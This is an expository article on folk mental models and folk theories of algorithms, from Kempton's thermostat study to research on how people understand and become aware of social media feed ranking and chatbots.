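# Folk mental models of algorithms: how ordinary people understand them, across groups and over time

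## Mental models, folk theories and the systems they describe

Folk mental models of algorithms are the beliefs that people without technical training hold about how automated systems work. An algorithm is a procedure that a computer follows. The algorithms most people meet every day select, rank or recommend content, such as posts on Facebook or videos on TikTok. Few users know how these systems work, but many have ideas about it and act on them. Some post in the evening because they think more people will see the post, or like a friend's post to help it reach more people. Research on such beliefs has grown quickly since about 2018, and people have since begun to form beliefs about chatbots such as ChatGPT too. The field's two main concepts, the mental model and the folk theory, come from earlier studies of physics students, pocket calculators and home heating.

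### Two theories of a thermostat

Home heating is a good first example because engineers agree on what a thermostat does. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), Willett Kempton interviewed Michigan residents about how they heated their homes and found two theories of how a thermostat works. In the feedback theory, the thermostat switches the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room is warm enough, and the furnace runs at a constant rate. In the valve theory, the thermostat controls how much heat comes out, as a tap controls water. Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, compared adjusting the thermostat to stepping on a gas pedal. For ordinary American furnaces, the feedback theory is roughly right and the valve theory is wrong.

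Suppose two people come home on a cold evening to houses at 60°F. Both want 68°F, and both furnaces warm the air by four degrees an hour. The one with the feedback theory sets the dial to 68 and waits. The one with the valve theory sets it to 80 to get a stronger flow of heat, meaning to turn it down later, as Bill said he might. Both houses reach 68 after two hours. If the second person turns the dial back to 68 at that moment, both have used the same amount of fuel, but otherwise the second furnace keeps heating the house towards 80.

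The valve theory is wrong, but it can still help people get warm. Heating the air to 68 degrees isn't quite enough, because the walls, the furniture and the person's clothes are still cold when the air reaches that temperature. A spell of hotter air makes up for this. Kempton found other cases where the valve theory works. People who hold it turn the heat up when the weather gets colder, which is sensible in a house with drafty rooms. They also expect a higher setting to burn more fuel. They are right, although the reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its walls. One woman said her husband reasoned from the feedback theory that turning the heat down at night saves nothing, since the furnace has to warm everything up again in the morning. His theory of the thermostat was better, but he got the answer wrong because he had no theory of heat loss.

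In *The Design of Everyday Things*, the cognitive scientist Don Norman (2013) is much more critical of the valve theory than Kempton. He calls it erroneous and says that people who act on it overshoot, end up too hot and waste energy. Norman and Kempton agree about how the heating works, but differ on whether people turn the dial back in time and on how much the lag in comfort matters. Kempton supported his point about comfort with a thought experiment and admitted that nobody had worked out the quantities, so his defence of the valve theory is plausible but unmeasured.

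Kempton's evidence on behaviour is also thinner than later summaries suggest. He had two years of hourly thermostat records from 26 New Jersey townhouses. In one house the setting changed around waking, noon and dinner. In another it changed at least hourly whenever somebody was up, and ranged from 61°F to 85°F. He took the first pattern as a sign of the feedback theory and the second as a sign of the valve theory. Gentner (2002), in the encyclopedia article *Mental Models, Psychology of*, counts this match between theory and behaviour as evidence that mental models influence real decisions. But nobody had interviewed those households, and Kempton noted that a family quarrelling over the temperature would produce the same record. A later British study, *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, found people whose ideas fitted the feedback theory, but needed other theories as well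 to describe what its participants thought. In *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, which followed 47 flats for a year, about a quarter of households hardly touched the controls, which is consistent with holding either theory or none.

Kempton estimated from a handful of small samples that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. In one of them, a survey of 43 college students, the share who would turn the dial past the temperature they wanted ranged from 24% to 46%, depending on which questions about similar situations came first. Questions also influenced Bill's thinking. During his interview, he worked out a partial feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace went on and off by itself at night. Seven months later, he said that the questioning had "forced it upon me" and that he had since forgotten it.

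### Mental models

The idea of a mental model goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality. Craik thought that people run these models faster than events unfold and use the results to decide what to do (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024, *Reasoning about possibilities*). A model need not look like the thing it represents. Craik's example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of shafts and gears that predicted the tides correctly but looked nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea.

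Philip Johnson-Laird later used the term "mental model" for something more short-lived. On his account, someone who hears that the cup is left of the plate, and the plate left of the fork, pictures the layout and sees that the cup is left of the fork, without applying any formal rule of logic. Gentner treats research on these temporary models as separate from research on lasting knowledge about how things work. Beliefs about algorithms mostly belong to the lasting kind, for which Gentner's definition is the plainest available: a mental model is whatever picture of a subject or situation a person uses to understand it, reason about it and predict what will happen.

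In practice, these models are less tidy than the definition. *Some Observations on Mental Models* (Norman, 1983) describes experienced users of pocket calculators solving arithmetic problems while thinking aloud. They pressed the clear button several times before each problem, even on machines that did not need clearing. One person always pressed the enter key twice and called it "just a superstition, but it makes me feel more comfortable". Norman thought this fairly sensible, because an extra press takes almost no effort and people who follow one rule for every calculator don't have to remember what each machine needs. He concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, and that people mix up their models of similar devices. The models are usually inaccurate too, but they must work well enough for the person to get a result.

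He also separated four things that are easy to run together:

- the system itself, *t*;
- an accurate account of the system, such as an engineer's, *C(t)*;
- the user's mental model of it, *M(t)*;
- the researcher's reconstruction of the user's model, *C(M(t))*.

A study of what users believe can only report *C(M(t))*, the researcher's model of the user's mental model. To call a user's belief wrong, the researcher also needs *C(t)*, a model of the system itself. Any heating engineer can supply one for a thermostat.

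### Folk theories and related terms

Researchers who study social media more often speak of folk theories. Kempton had used the word "folk" because a social group shares these theories and picks them up from daily life, and "theory" because people apply them to many similar cases, predict with them and act on them. The psychologists Susan Gelman and Cristine Legare define folk theories as "intuitive causal explanatory theories" that people use to explain, interpret and intervene in the world. *The Algorithm and the User* (DeVito, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) compares this definition with three others in use. All four treat the knowledge as informal, but they differ on how far a folk theory has to give a cause, and only one mentions that it circulates among people. The choice of definition affects what a study will find, because a user who merely senses that something is meddling with the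 feed holds a folk theory on a loose definition, but perhaps not on Gelman and Legare's.

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) describes folk theories as including a wider range of ideas than mental models, such as ideas about the motives of a system's builders. Taina Bucher's *The algorithmic imaginary* (2016) offers an example of each. She interviewed a musician she calls Michael, who promoted his albums on Facebook. He had noticed that a post without likes, comments or shares in its first ten minutes or so sinks down the feed and gets lost. This is a mental model, because he can use it to predict a post's reach and can test it on his next post. Michael also suspected that Facebook only showcases posts that people have paid to promote. If we add the obvious reason, that the company wants musicians to buy promotion, this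 becomes a belief about why Facebook wants his post to reach few people, which fits the broader description of a folk theory.

Either of Michael's beliefs could be true while the other is false. They also lead to different actions. The ten-minute rule helps him choose an evening and a wording, while the suspicion gives him a reason to pay or quit. Gentner says the two terms overlap, however, with mental models usually the more specific, and she describes the two folk theories of the thermostat as mental models. In what follows, "mental model" means a person's picture of how a system behaves, and "folk theory" means an informal and often shared explanation that may also cover the reasons behind that behavior.

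Bucher's term, the algorithmic imaginary, is broader still. It covers how people think about what algorithms are, how they work and what they should be, and what those thoughts lead people to feel and do. One of her interviewees, Lena, had moved from rural Texas to New York. Her feed was full of conservative posts, which she attributed to the friends she had added in high school. She was annoyed, thought the algorithm should do better, and apparently posted more about the Democrats to push back. The algorithmic imaginary includes her annoyance, her view of what the algorithm should do and her attempt to push back, as well as the explanation for the posts that a mental model would cover.

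Bucher argues that people's beliefs about a feed algorithm can change the algorithm itself, whereas a thermostat stays a switch however many people treat it as a valve. The algorithm learns from what users do, so when they click strategically because of their beliefs, they change the data it learns from and, eventually, its behaviour. The mechanism is real, but her interviews could not show how large the effect is. She recruited people who had tweeted about the Facebook algorithm, and 25 of the 47 she wrote to replied, so everyone in the study already had something to say about it.

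Algorithm awareness means only knowing that an algorithm is at work, whatever one believes about how it works. A user without it may think that Facebook shows every post by every friend, and conclude that a friend who has vanished from the feed has stopped posting. Estimates of how many users are aware vary widely between studies.

Algorithm literacy requires awareness of algorithms, accurate knowledge of them and the skill to deal with them, so a person can have an elaborate folk theory and little literacy. Gagrčin, Naab and Grub (2024) reviewed 169 publications in *Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy* and counted 102 that looked at how users see algorithms and only 15 that checked users' knowledge against facts. Researchers also can't simply ask people how much they know. Michael told Bucher that he had "no clue what the actual algorithm is", then explained how to write a post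 that the algorithm would spread. Bill called himself ignorant about thermostats in the same interview in which he gave a complete theory of how one works.

### How a feed gets its order

Platforms keep the details of their ranking systems secret, but the general scheme is known. When a user opens the app, the software collects candidate posts from accounts the user follows, and often from other accounts too. It then uses a statistical model trained on past behaviour to estimate how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company has set for that kind of reaction, adds up the results to get a score for the post, and sorts the posts by score. According to Popowski and colleagues, most big platforms use some mixture of likes, shares, comments, views and dwell time (how long a user stays on a post), and usually favour newer posts.

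Here is a made-up example with three posts. A like counts 1, a comment 5 and a share 10.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's political rant | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 1.18 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Local news story | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

The rant scores 0.08 × 1 + 0.12 × 5 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.18, so it goes on top, although the user is far more likely to like the photo. If the company decides that comments and shares count for too much and cuts their weights to 1 and 2, the photo comes first with 0.36, followed by the rant with 0.30 and the news story with 0.18. If the company instead keeps the old weights but halves a post's score for each day of its age, and the rant is a day old while the photo is new, the rant drops to 0.59 and the photo narrowly ranks above it.

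Real feeds use many more predictions, as well as extra rules for things like advertisements and posts that break the platform's policies, but the toy version shows where human intentions come in. Someone at the company decided that a comment is worth five likes without deciding that this user should see a rant. Folk theories about what the company wants are therefore reasonable in principle, though they often imagine a much more personal decision than anyone made.

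### How a language model produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a system trained on text to predict what comes next. It builds each answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time rather than picking from a stock of finished answers. The software takes the whole conversation so far, calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Nearly all the probability falls on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but it spreads over many names after "A good name for a cat is". The software usually draws at random from the likelier options, so the same question can produce different answers.

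The model calculates the probabilities using billions of numbers called parameters. Developers train the model by running it over an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusting the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Then they train it further on sample conversations, people's ratings of its answers, and problems with checkable solutions. This later training turns a system that continues text into one that answers questions, but it can still give false answers as fluently as true ones.

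Many current chatbots also generate intermediate reasoning before the reply, and some can search the web or run programs. The results are added to the conversation as text, and the next token depends on them too. So the common guess that a chatbot looks things up is sometimes right, as is the guess that it makes up every answer from its training alone, depending on the product and the question.

### Why users cannot look inside

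Anyone who doubts the feedback theory of the thermostat can check it by taking off the cover and finding the switch. Users can't check their theories about a feed this way, because they see the order of the posts but not the scores, and the companies treat the weights as trade secrets. Comparing notes with a friend is of limited help because the friend's feed runs on different predictions. The system also keeps changing, so if Michael's post does badly, he can't tell whether the cause was his wording, his listeners' mood or a new set of weights.

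Some developers of language models publish their models' parameters and others keep them secret. Publication does little to help ordinary users understand a model, because the parameters are billions of numbers rather than written rules, and even specialists can interpret them only in part. A chatbot company may also give the model instructions that the user never sees, or notes from the user's earlier conversations, and it may replace the model within months.

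Researchers are in much the same position as users, since they lack what Norman calls *C(t)*. Gagrčin and colleagues note that secrecy, constant change and differences between platforms stop even experts from making factually correct statements about the particular process at work. Studies that test knowledge therefore mostly stick to undisputed facts, such as that Facebook personalises its feed. A researcher can safely mark as wrong the belief that everyone sees the same feed, but not Michael's ten-minute rule, which may be true.

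People can sometimes predict what an algorithm will do without knowing how it works, though. Popowski and colleagues chose 25 ranking algorithms and showed each of 1,250 participants a feed of political posts ordered by one of them, with no explanation. Participants then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They did well when the algorithm ranked posts by one familiar idea and measured it much as they would have judged it themselves, even when the algorithm was a large language model. Their answers were close to chance when the idea was unfamiliar, when the ranking combined several ideas, or when their judgments differed from the algorithm's measurements. This was true even for some algorithms that did little more than count words. Commercial feed scores, which add up likes, comments, shares and viewing time, look much like the rankings that combined several ideas.

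## Knowing that an algorithm is at work

Everyone in Popowski and colleagues' experiment knew that an algorithm had ordered the posts, because their task was to predict its choices. Ordinary users aren't told this, and those who don't know about the algorithm can't have a theory of how it ranks posts. Researchers therefore measure awareness of an algorithm separately from beliefs about how it works.

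### Forty Facebook users and the posts they missed

*I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. The fieldwork ran from April to November 2013, according to Social Science Space. The researchers asked participants to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted a story for all her friends to see, and whether it would appear in their own feed. Twenty-five (62.5%) expected to see it and didn't know that Facebook hid anything. They thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or didn't look often enough. The other 15 knew that Facebook filtered the feed. Well-educated people could also be unaware of the filtering. When some of the same researchers asked around informally, a prize-winning professor of medicine replied, "Why in the world would they do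 that?"

The researchers then used FeedVis, a program they had built, to show each participant two columns of stories. One column held the stories Facebook had placed in the person's feed over the past week or less, and the other held everything the person's friends had posted, including what Facebook had left out. Fifteen of the unaware participants were very surprised at how long the second column was, and one compared the experience to waking up in *The Matrix*.

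Eleven participants found that they had been wrong about particular friends. Seven had assumed that these friends never posted, and a few thought that a friend had left Facebook. One woman had never seen posts from a certain friend and had concluded that they weren't close. People who don't know about the algorithm still have a theory of what their feed shows, but they attribute it to their friends.

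Nineteen of the 40 participants, including some who already knew about the filter, were dissatisfied or angry about the missing stories. More than half of the 40 came to accept the filter during the session, often because the hidden stories were things like birthday greetings between other people. When invited to rearrange the results, participants moved an average of 43% of their friends to a different category, but only 17% of the stories. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since there were three categories for friends and two for stories. Participants also came up with theories of how the filter worked, and *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016) describes ten such theories.

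Two to six months later, the researchers emailed the participants, and 30 replied. Twenty-one said they had started to influence what they saw, mainly by changing the feed's settings or the way they interacted with friends. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied. The woman who had misjudged her friendship had stopped using Facebook because "I felt like I was being lied to".

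The evidence on what people did afterwards is weaker than the evidence on what they had believed. Eslami and colleagues report that 83% had changed their behaviour, but they also mention nine people who reported no change, which would make the share 70%. They also suggested answers in their email by giving two examples of changes, liking more posts and sorting the feed by "Most Recent", and the latter was among the most common changes people reported. The study had no control group, and nobody checked what participants did on Facebook.

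Of the 15 aware participants, only three had heard about the filter from the news or other people. Twelve had noticed that they saw some friends much more than others, and seven had reasoned that with so many posts there had to be a filter. The aware participants opened Facebook 27 times a day on average, against seven for the unaware. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group were aware, and Facebook shows such managers how many people each post reached. Years of membership made no detectable difference to awareness. Eslami and colleagues concluded that users learn about the algorithm by engaging actively with the site. This is plausible for the page managers, but for people who adjusted their settings, awareness is just as likely to have come first, because someone who already knows about a filter has a reason to look for its controls.

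Rader and Gray published a survey in the same year that seems to contradict the 62.5%. They asked Facebook users whether the News Feed showed them every post their friends made, and let them explain in their own words. Most said no. The wording may account for part of the difference, since asking about "every post" is likely to make people suspect that some are missing, whereas the question about Sarah offers little hint of this. A "no" also doesn't prove that someone knows about an algorithm, because people can miss posts when they log in too late or when a friend hides something from them. Rader and Gray's respondents gave a wide range of explanations.

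### Awareness in Norway

Neither study can show how common awareness is in a whole country. Gran, Booth and Bucher (2021), in *Kjennskap til algoritmer*, come much closer with two surveys of a Norwegian web panel, which covered 1,558 people in autumn 2016 and 1,624 in autumn 2018. They weighted the answers to match the population by gender, age, region and education. Respondents rated how much they knew about the use of algorithms to present recommendations, advertisements and other online content, with Spotify, YouTube, social media and online newspapers as examples. The share who reported no awareness fell from 58.2% in 2016 to 40.6% in 2018. In 2018 another 20.8% called their awareness low, and only 12.4% called it high or very high.

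| Share reporting no awareness | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 53.0% | 33.5% |
| Women | 63.5% | 47.9% |
| Aged 15–29 | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| Aged 30–49 | 48.3% | 25.7% |
| Aged 50 and over | 77.5% | 59.7% |
| No higher education | 64.1% | 46.2% |
| Shorter higher education | 49.7% | 31.3% |
| Longer higher education | 35.7% | 23.9% |

The gap between men and women grew from 10.5 to 14.4 percentage points. Gran and colleagues say that age differences shrank, which is true between the oldest and youngest groups. But people aged 30 to 49 caught up with the young so quickly that the gap between them and the over-50s widened from 29 points to 34. Nothing in the surveys explains the overall rise in awareness. The researchers guess that it had to do with the EU's new data protection law, which took effect in May 2018, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data that spring.

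They also sorted the 2018 respondents into six types. The *unaware* (41%) are 53 years old on average, and 77% of them have no education beyond secondary school. Most of the *uncertain* (12%) report low awareness and have neutral or mildly positive views. The *affirmative* (12%) are the youngest, with an average age of 34, and like what algorithms do for them. The *neutral* (11%) have some knowledge of algorithms and neither like nor dislike them much. The *sceptics* (14%) have a little or some knowledge of algorithms and mostly view them negatively. The *critical* (10%) report high or very high awareness, and 88% of them dislike advertisements chosen by algorithms.

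These types are useful descriptions, but they are weak evidence that age or education shapes what people think of algorithms. The researchers put everyone with no awareness into the first type and used a statistical procedure to form the other five from a combination of awareness, attitudes, gender, age, education and place of residence. Since the procedure used age and education to form the groups, we would expect the groups to differ in both. The table above is better evidence of a divide.

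### A quiz on AI in everyday products

Gran and colleagues relied on people's own reports of what they knew, but the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested people's knowledge. In December 2022, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, 11,004 US adults answered six multiple-choice questions for Pew's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*. Thirty percent got all six right, 38% got three to five, and 31% got two or fewer.

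The hardest question, which also appears in Pew Research Center's online quiz *Test your awareness of artificial intelligence in everyday life*, asked which of four email features uses AI: marking a message as read once the user opens it, sending a message at a scheduled time, classing a message as spam, or sorting messages by date. The spam filter is the right answer, and 51% of respondents chose it. Respondents did best on fitness trackers, which 68% answered correctly, while 64% recognised AI in product recommendations and 57% in playlist recommendations.

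The differences between groups resemble the Norwegian ones. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 53% got everything right, compared with 14% of those with a high school education or less. Three quarters of adults under 30 knew that customer service chatbots use AI, but only 45% of those aged 65 and over did. Men were more likely than women to get everything right (38% versus 23%).

Part of the gender gap may come from guessing. Each of the six questions had four answers and a "not sure" option, which women chose more often than men on every question. If a man and a woman each know three answers, and he guesses at the rest while she ticks "not sure", he gets 3.75 right on average and she gets 3. But guessing is unlikely to explain the whole gap in perfect scores, because even someone who knows five answers and guesses blindly at the sixth gets full marks only one time in four.

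The quiz tests whether people can tell AI from other software, which isn't quite the same as awareness of algorithms. Sorting email by date takes an algorithm too, but the quiz counts it as a wrong answer, along with programming a home thermostat. Some of the right answers also depend on the product. A customer service chatbot may use a large language model or a short list of scripted replies, and a respondent who has only used the scripted kind has a fair reason to hesitate to call it AI.

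People who can recognise AI in a quiz may not notice it in daily life. Of those who answered all six questions correctly, only 44% said they interacted with AI several times a day or more. Many of the others presumably do so without noticing, for example through their email spam filter.

### Why the measures disagree

The simplest method is to ask people how much they know, as Gran and colleagues did. They warn that some respondents will boast, and that men may boast more than women. Self-rated understanding can also misrepresent whether people know an algorithm is at work. In 2018, 53% of American Facebook users told Pew Research Center that they did not understand why certain posts appeared in their feed and others did not. Many of them could still have known that something was selecting the posts. One of Eslami's aware participants reported knowing "there's something going on" without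 knowing what. A person who thinks the feed lists every post, newest first, has nothing to be puzzled about and may report a good understanding. One student quoted in MediaShift's *New Research Shows Students Are Largely Unaware of News Personalization* (2017) believed the feed was in that order.

Scales are meant to be more thorough. Zarouali, Boerman and de Vreese introduced the Algorithmic Media Content Awareness scale, or AMCA, in *Is this recommended by an algorithm?* (2021), and tested it for Facebook, YouTube and Netflix. It has 13 items in four groups:

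- **Content filtering:** algorithms show different people different content.
- **Automated decisions:** algorithms choose content without human judgment.
- **Interplay with the user:** what algorithms recommend depends on what the user does online.
- **Ethics:** recommendations can carry human prejudices and stereotypes.

Each of the scale's 13 items states a fact, and respondents rate their awareness of it from "not at all aware" to "completely aware". These are self-ratings, so no answer can be marked wrong. In *Psychometric Properties of the Turkish Version of the Algorithmic Media Content Awareness*, Yasan Ak and Kamalı Arslantaş (2024) gave a translation to 414 Turkish students and found that the answers were consistent across items, with a reliability of 0.90 out of a possible 1. But people who overrate themselves on every item are consistent too. The item about human judgment is also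 debatable. A respondent who knows that company staff decide how much a comment or a share counts could reasonably disagree with it, and so score lower than someone who knows less.

Knowledge tests keep people from simply overstating what they know, but they require undisputed facts. Gagrčin and colleagues give the example of a scale covering both where algorithms are used and how they work, which Dogruel and colleagues developed and tested on 1,041 German internet users. Researchers can also look for false beliefs, such as the belief that algorithms are free of bias. Zarouali, Helberger and de Vreese did this in *Investigating Algorithmic Misconceptions in a Media Context*, with a representative sample of 2,106 people in the Netherlands. A third option is to describe a concrete situation and ask what would happen, as Eslami and colleagues did with Sarah. *Survey Questionnaires and the Measurement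 of Algorithmic Awareness in Social Research*, a conference paper from the University of Naples, favours such scenarios because people find it hard to judge their own awareness in the abstract.

The field is still young, and researchers don't often use several measures on the same people, so differences between the measures matter more. In *What do we know about algorithmic literacy?* (2023), Oeldorf-Hirsch and Neubaum attribute the variety of theories and measures partly to the secrecy of the algorithms. They also ask how much users should have to know and how much developers should have to disclose. A later review by Gagrčin and colleagues covers 169 works published up to September 2023. Of these, 117 deal with what people know or believe about algorithms, 79 with feelings and attitudes, and 40 with what people do. Only 25 rely on an ordinary survey alone, which matters because interviews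 can uncover what people believe but can't show how common those beliefs are. The reviewers note a lack of studies that follow awareness over time.

### "Facebook decides what I see"

Suppose a woman says that Facebook decides what she sees but has never heard the word "algorithm". In the Norwegian survey she might well report no awareness, unless the examples of Spotify and YouTube helped her guess what the question was about. Gran and colleagues acknowledge that people may know about algorithms by another name, but they used the word because they also wanted to find out how many people knew it. She would have similar trouble with the AMCA, because its items also use the word when describing what algorithms do. Eslami and colleagues would have counted her as aware, as they did a participant who said only that the News Feed doesn't show everything people post, "just certain things".

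If a user says that Facebook decides what she sees, whether she is aware of the algorithm depends on what she means by "decides". Yasan Ak and Kamalı Arslantaş quote a definition by Hargittai and colleagues, on which awareness means knowing that "a dynamic system is in place" that can tailor what a user sees. A person can meet this definition without knowing the word "algorithm". If she thinks that Facebook's computers pick posts according to what she clicks on, she is aware of the algorithm in every way that matters for using the feed. If she pictures an employee choosing posts for everybody, as a newspaper editor does, she knows that posts are selected but not that an algorithm selects them. An interviewer could find out which she means by asking how Facebook decides and whether her sister would see the same posts.

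A survey that uses only the word "algorithm" can't distinguish people who don't know the word from people who don't know about the filtering, so the Norwegian figure of 41% probably includes some people who knew about the filtering. Other people claim knowledge they don't have, which lowers the figure. Nobody has measured how far the two errors cancel out. MediaShift's account of the student interviews has the same weakness, since it reports that the words "algorithm" and "personalization" rarely came up. The students' belief that Facebook puts the newest stories on top is much better evidence that they didn't know about the ranking.

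### Newer surveys

All the figures so far date from 2013 to 2022. Awareness has probably risen since then, but the newer surveys don't show by how much, because they cover other topics. In April 2025, the Dutch research firm Invior sent a questionnaire on algorithms and AI in decisions about people to 10,000 members of its citizens' panel. According to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide about*, nearly two in five respondents didn't know that they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes an important decision about them. This result measures knowledge of the law, and a person can know that a bank's computer turned down a loan without knowing that European rules allow an appeal to a human. Pew's yearly question about how much Americans have heard about AI doesn't measure awareness of algorithms either, since people can hear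 a lot about AI without learning that it orders their feed.

For its *AI Opinion Monitor*, the research consortium AlgoSoc surveyed around 4,000 people in the Netherlands and asked about their ability to recognise AI in the films, songs and articles that apps offer them. But AlgoSoc first explained what AI is and told respondents that "Many websites use AI to show you more content and ads you like". Some respondents will have learned this from the introduction, so their answers can't show whether they knew it before the survey.

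## What people believe about feeds, and where the beliefs come from

Once people know that something selects the posts they see, many form ideas about how it chooses. Researchers have collected these ideas in a laboratory, in interviews and surveys, and from a wave of angry tweets. Their lists of folk theories differ greatly, mainly because they asked different questions.

### Ten theories about the Facebook feed

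*First I "like" it, then I hide it* contains the best-known list, ten folk theories put forward by the 40 Facebook users who compared their feeds with everything their friends had posted. Quartz quoted participants on all ten in *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious*.

| Theory | What people believed |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | The more a user interacts with a friend, the more of that friend's posts appear |
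| Global popularity | Posts with many likes and comments reach more people |
| Format | Some types of post reach more people; one user thought plain text did better than photos or videos |
| Narcissus | Users see more of people who are like them, such as fellow rugby players |
| Original content | A user's own photo travels further than one from somebody else's page |
| Control panel | Hiding posts and changing settings shapes the feed |
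| Loud and quiet friends | Friends who post constantly crowd out the others |
| Fresh blood | New friends appear more often |
| Randomness | Facebook shows a random share of each friend's posts |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook is powerful, sees everything and is beyond understanding |

The paper's title comes from a participant who liked posts and then hid them, because liking something didn't mean wanting to hear about it all the time. This person was combining the personal engagement theory, under which liking a post brings in more of the same kind, with the control panel theory, under which hiding the post counteracts that.

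Most of the ten theories are sensible guesses about a system that scores posts by how users are likely to react, but several predict the same feed. A rugby player who sees a lot of his teammates' posts in his feed may conclude that Facebook favours people from the same group. But he probably also likes and comments on his teammates' posts more than other people's, so a feed based only on personal engagement would look the same to him. The randomness theory is also hard to rule out, because users who can't see the scores can't tell a low score from bad luck.

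FeedVis, the program that displayed the missing posts, gave participants visible hints of what the algorithm was doing, which the researchers call "seams". Participants could see which posts Facebook had left out and which friends it mostly showed, and they quickly developed theories to explain the pattern. According to Joho the Blog's liveblog *Karrie Karahalios* (2017), Karahalios, one of the researchers, said in a talk that the people who already knew about the filter had four theories, including personal engagement. Participants seem to have developed the other theories after seeing the hints. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018) adds that the hints helped users develop and compare several theories.

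The theories were less useful for changing the feed. When researchers asked how they would change it, participants drew on only two theories, personal engagement and the control panel, and eight of the 40 couldn't think of anything. This makes sense, because most of the other theories involve causes that a reader can't influence. A woman who wants to see her cousin's story can comment on the cousin's posts, but she can't make the story popular or turn her cousin into a new friend. One participant with this task said of Facebook, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!"

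All 40 participants used FeedVis and spent the session answering questions about the feed, so we can't tell how much of their theorising came from the hints and how much from thinking hard about the subject, perhaps for the first time.

### The #RIPTwitter protest

In February 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would soon order tweets by their relevance to each user instead of by time. Twitter didn't make the change as described, but it added some smaller features that promoted relevant tweets. The report set off a protest under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. In *Algorithms ruin everything* (2017), DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz used the protest to study what people write about an algorithm when no researcher has asked them. They collected 102,827 English-language tweets. Research assistants sorted 10,050 of these by hand, and the researchers then trained a program to sort the rest and got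 similar results.

Of the tweets that the assistants sorted, 68% were negative and fewer than 1% were positive. Only 2,321 of the sorted tweets (23%) contained any theory of what the algorithm would do.

| Theory | Kind | What people expected | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Abstract | The algorithm will affect the timeline somehow | 778 | 33.5% |
| Opposition | Abstract | It will do away with the order by time | 713 | 30.7% |
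| Comparison | Abstract | Twitter will work like another platform, usually Facebook | 113 | 4.9% |
| Popularity | Operational | Popular tweets and accounts will come first | 270 | 11.6% |
| Platform-directed | Operational | People will see what Twitter wants them to see | 266 | 11.5% |
| Relevance | Operational | It will pick what it calculates that the user wants | 181 | 7.8% |

(For the opposition theory, the paper prints 20.7%. But 713 out of 2,321 is 30.7%, and the column only adds up to 100 with that figure.)

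An operational theory includes a criterion the algorithm will use to choose tweets, such as popularity, while an abstract theory is only that the algorithm will affect the timeline in some way. Only 7% of the tweets contained an operational theory. The tweet "Algorithms ruin everything" counts as a folk theory because DeVito and colleagues widened the usual definition to include opinions about a technology's consequences. Under Gelman and Legare's definition, which requires a causal explanation, many of the generic tweets would not count.

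People with specific complaints tended to have more specific theories. Among tweets that contained a theory, 47% of those that simply vented anger had the generic theory, while 69% of those that accused Twitter of being after money had the platform-directed one. The second match is nearly true by definition. DeVito and colleagues think people's theories may shape their reactions, but acknowledge that the reactions could instead shape the theories. For example, a sports fan who relies on Twitter for live scores will object to any reordering, and may then come up with a theory to support the objection.

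### Theories from Norway, Germany and Instagram

In 2019, a representative sample of Norwegians described in their own words what was good and bad about the consequences of algorithms. Ytre-Arne and Moe (2020), in *Folk theories of algorithms*, sorted the answers into five folk theories:

- Algorithms are confining: they narrow what people get to see.
- They are practical: they save people time and find useful things.
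- They are reductive: they work from a crude picture of each person.
- They are intangible: they are too vague or too well hidden to get hold of.
- They are exploitative: companies use them to profit at people's expense.

The main feeling in the answers was irritation. Ytre-Arne and Moe contrast this with digital resignation, in which people dislike what companies do with their data but have given up hope of controlling it. They see a small but real chance that irritation will lead to political action. But almost anyone asked about bad consequences will express some irritation, and people can stay irritated for years without acting on it.

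Researchers in Germany studied how widespread such theories are. They interviewed 30 internet users and identified five theories. The economic orientation theory is about the company's commercial interests, the personal interaction theory about the user's own behaviour, and the popularity theory about what other people like. According to the categorization theory, the system sorts users into groups. The algorithmic thinking theory credits algorithms with abilities they don't have. The researchers then turned the interviewees' explanations into 19 statements and presented them to 331 people, selected to match the German population by age, gender and education. Four of the theories were common among these people too, but the algorithmic thinking theory was not. The researchers think this is probably because it rests on mistaken assumptions. That can't be the whole explanation, since a false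 theory can be popular, as the valve theory of the thermostat was.

Prenga and Horneber (2025) interviewed 20 active Instagram users for *User Folk Theories of Instagram's Algorithm*, starting from the Norwegian list. They found all five of its theories and added three. The *controllable* theory is that users can influence or manage their algorithm. The *representative* theory is that a feed reveals its owner's interests and identity, so people can learn about others from their feeds. The *influential* theory is that the algorithm shapes what people think and do.

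Researchers who start with five categories are likely to find them, so the three additions are more informative than the confirmation of the original five. Prenga and Horneber consider the three distinctive of highly personalised platforms, but this is doubtful for the controllable theory, because a participant in the Facebook study already suspected that hiding the daily horoscope had kept similar posts away. The representative theory seems more likely to be new, because none of the earlier lists includes using a feed to understand another person.

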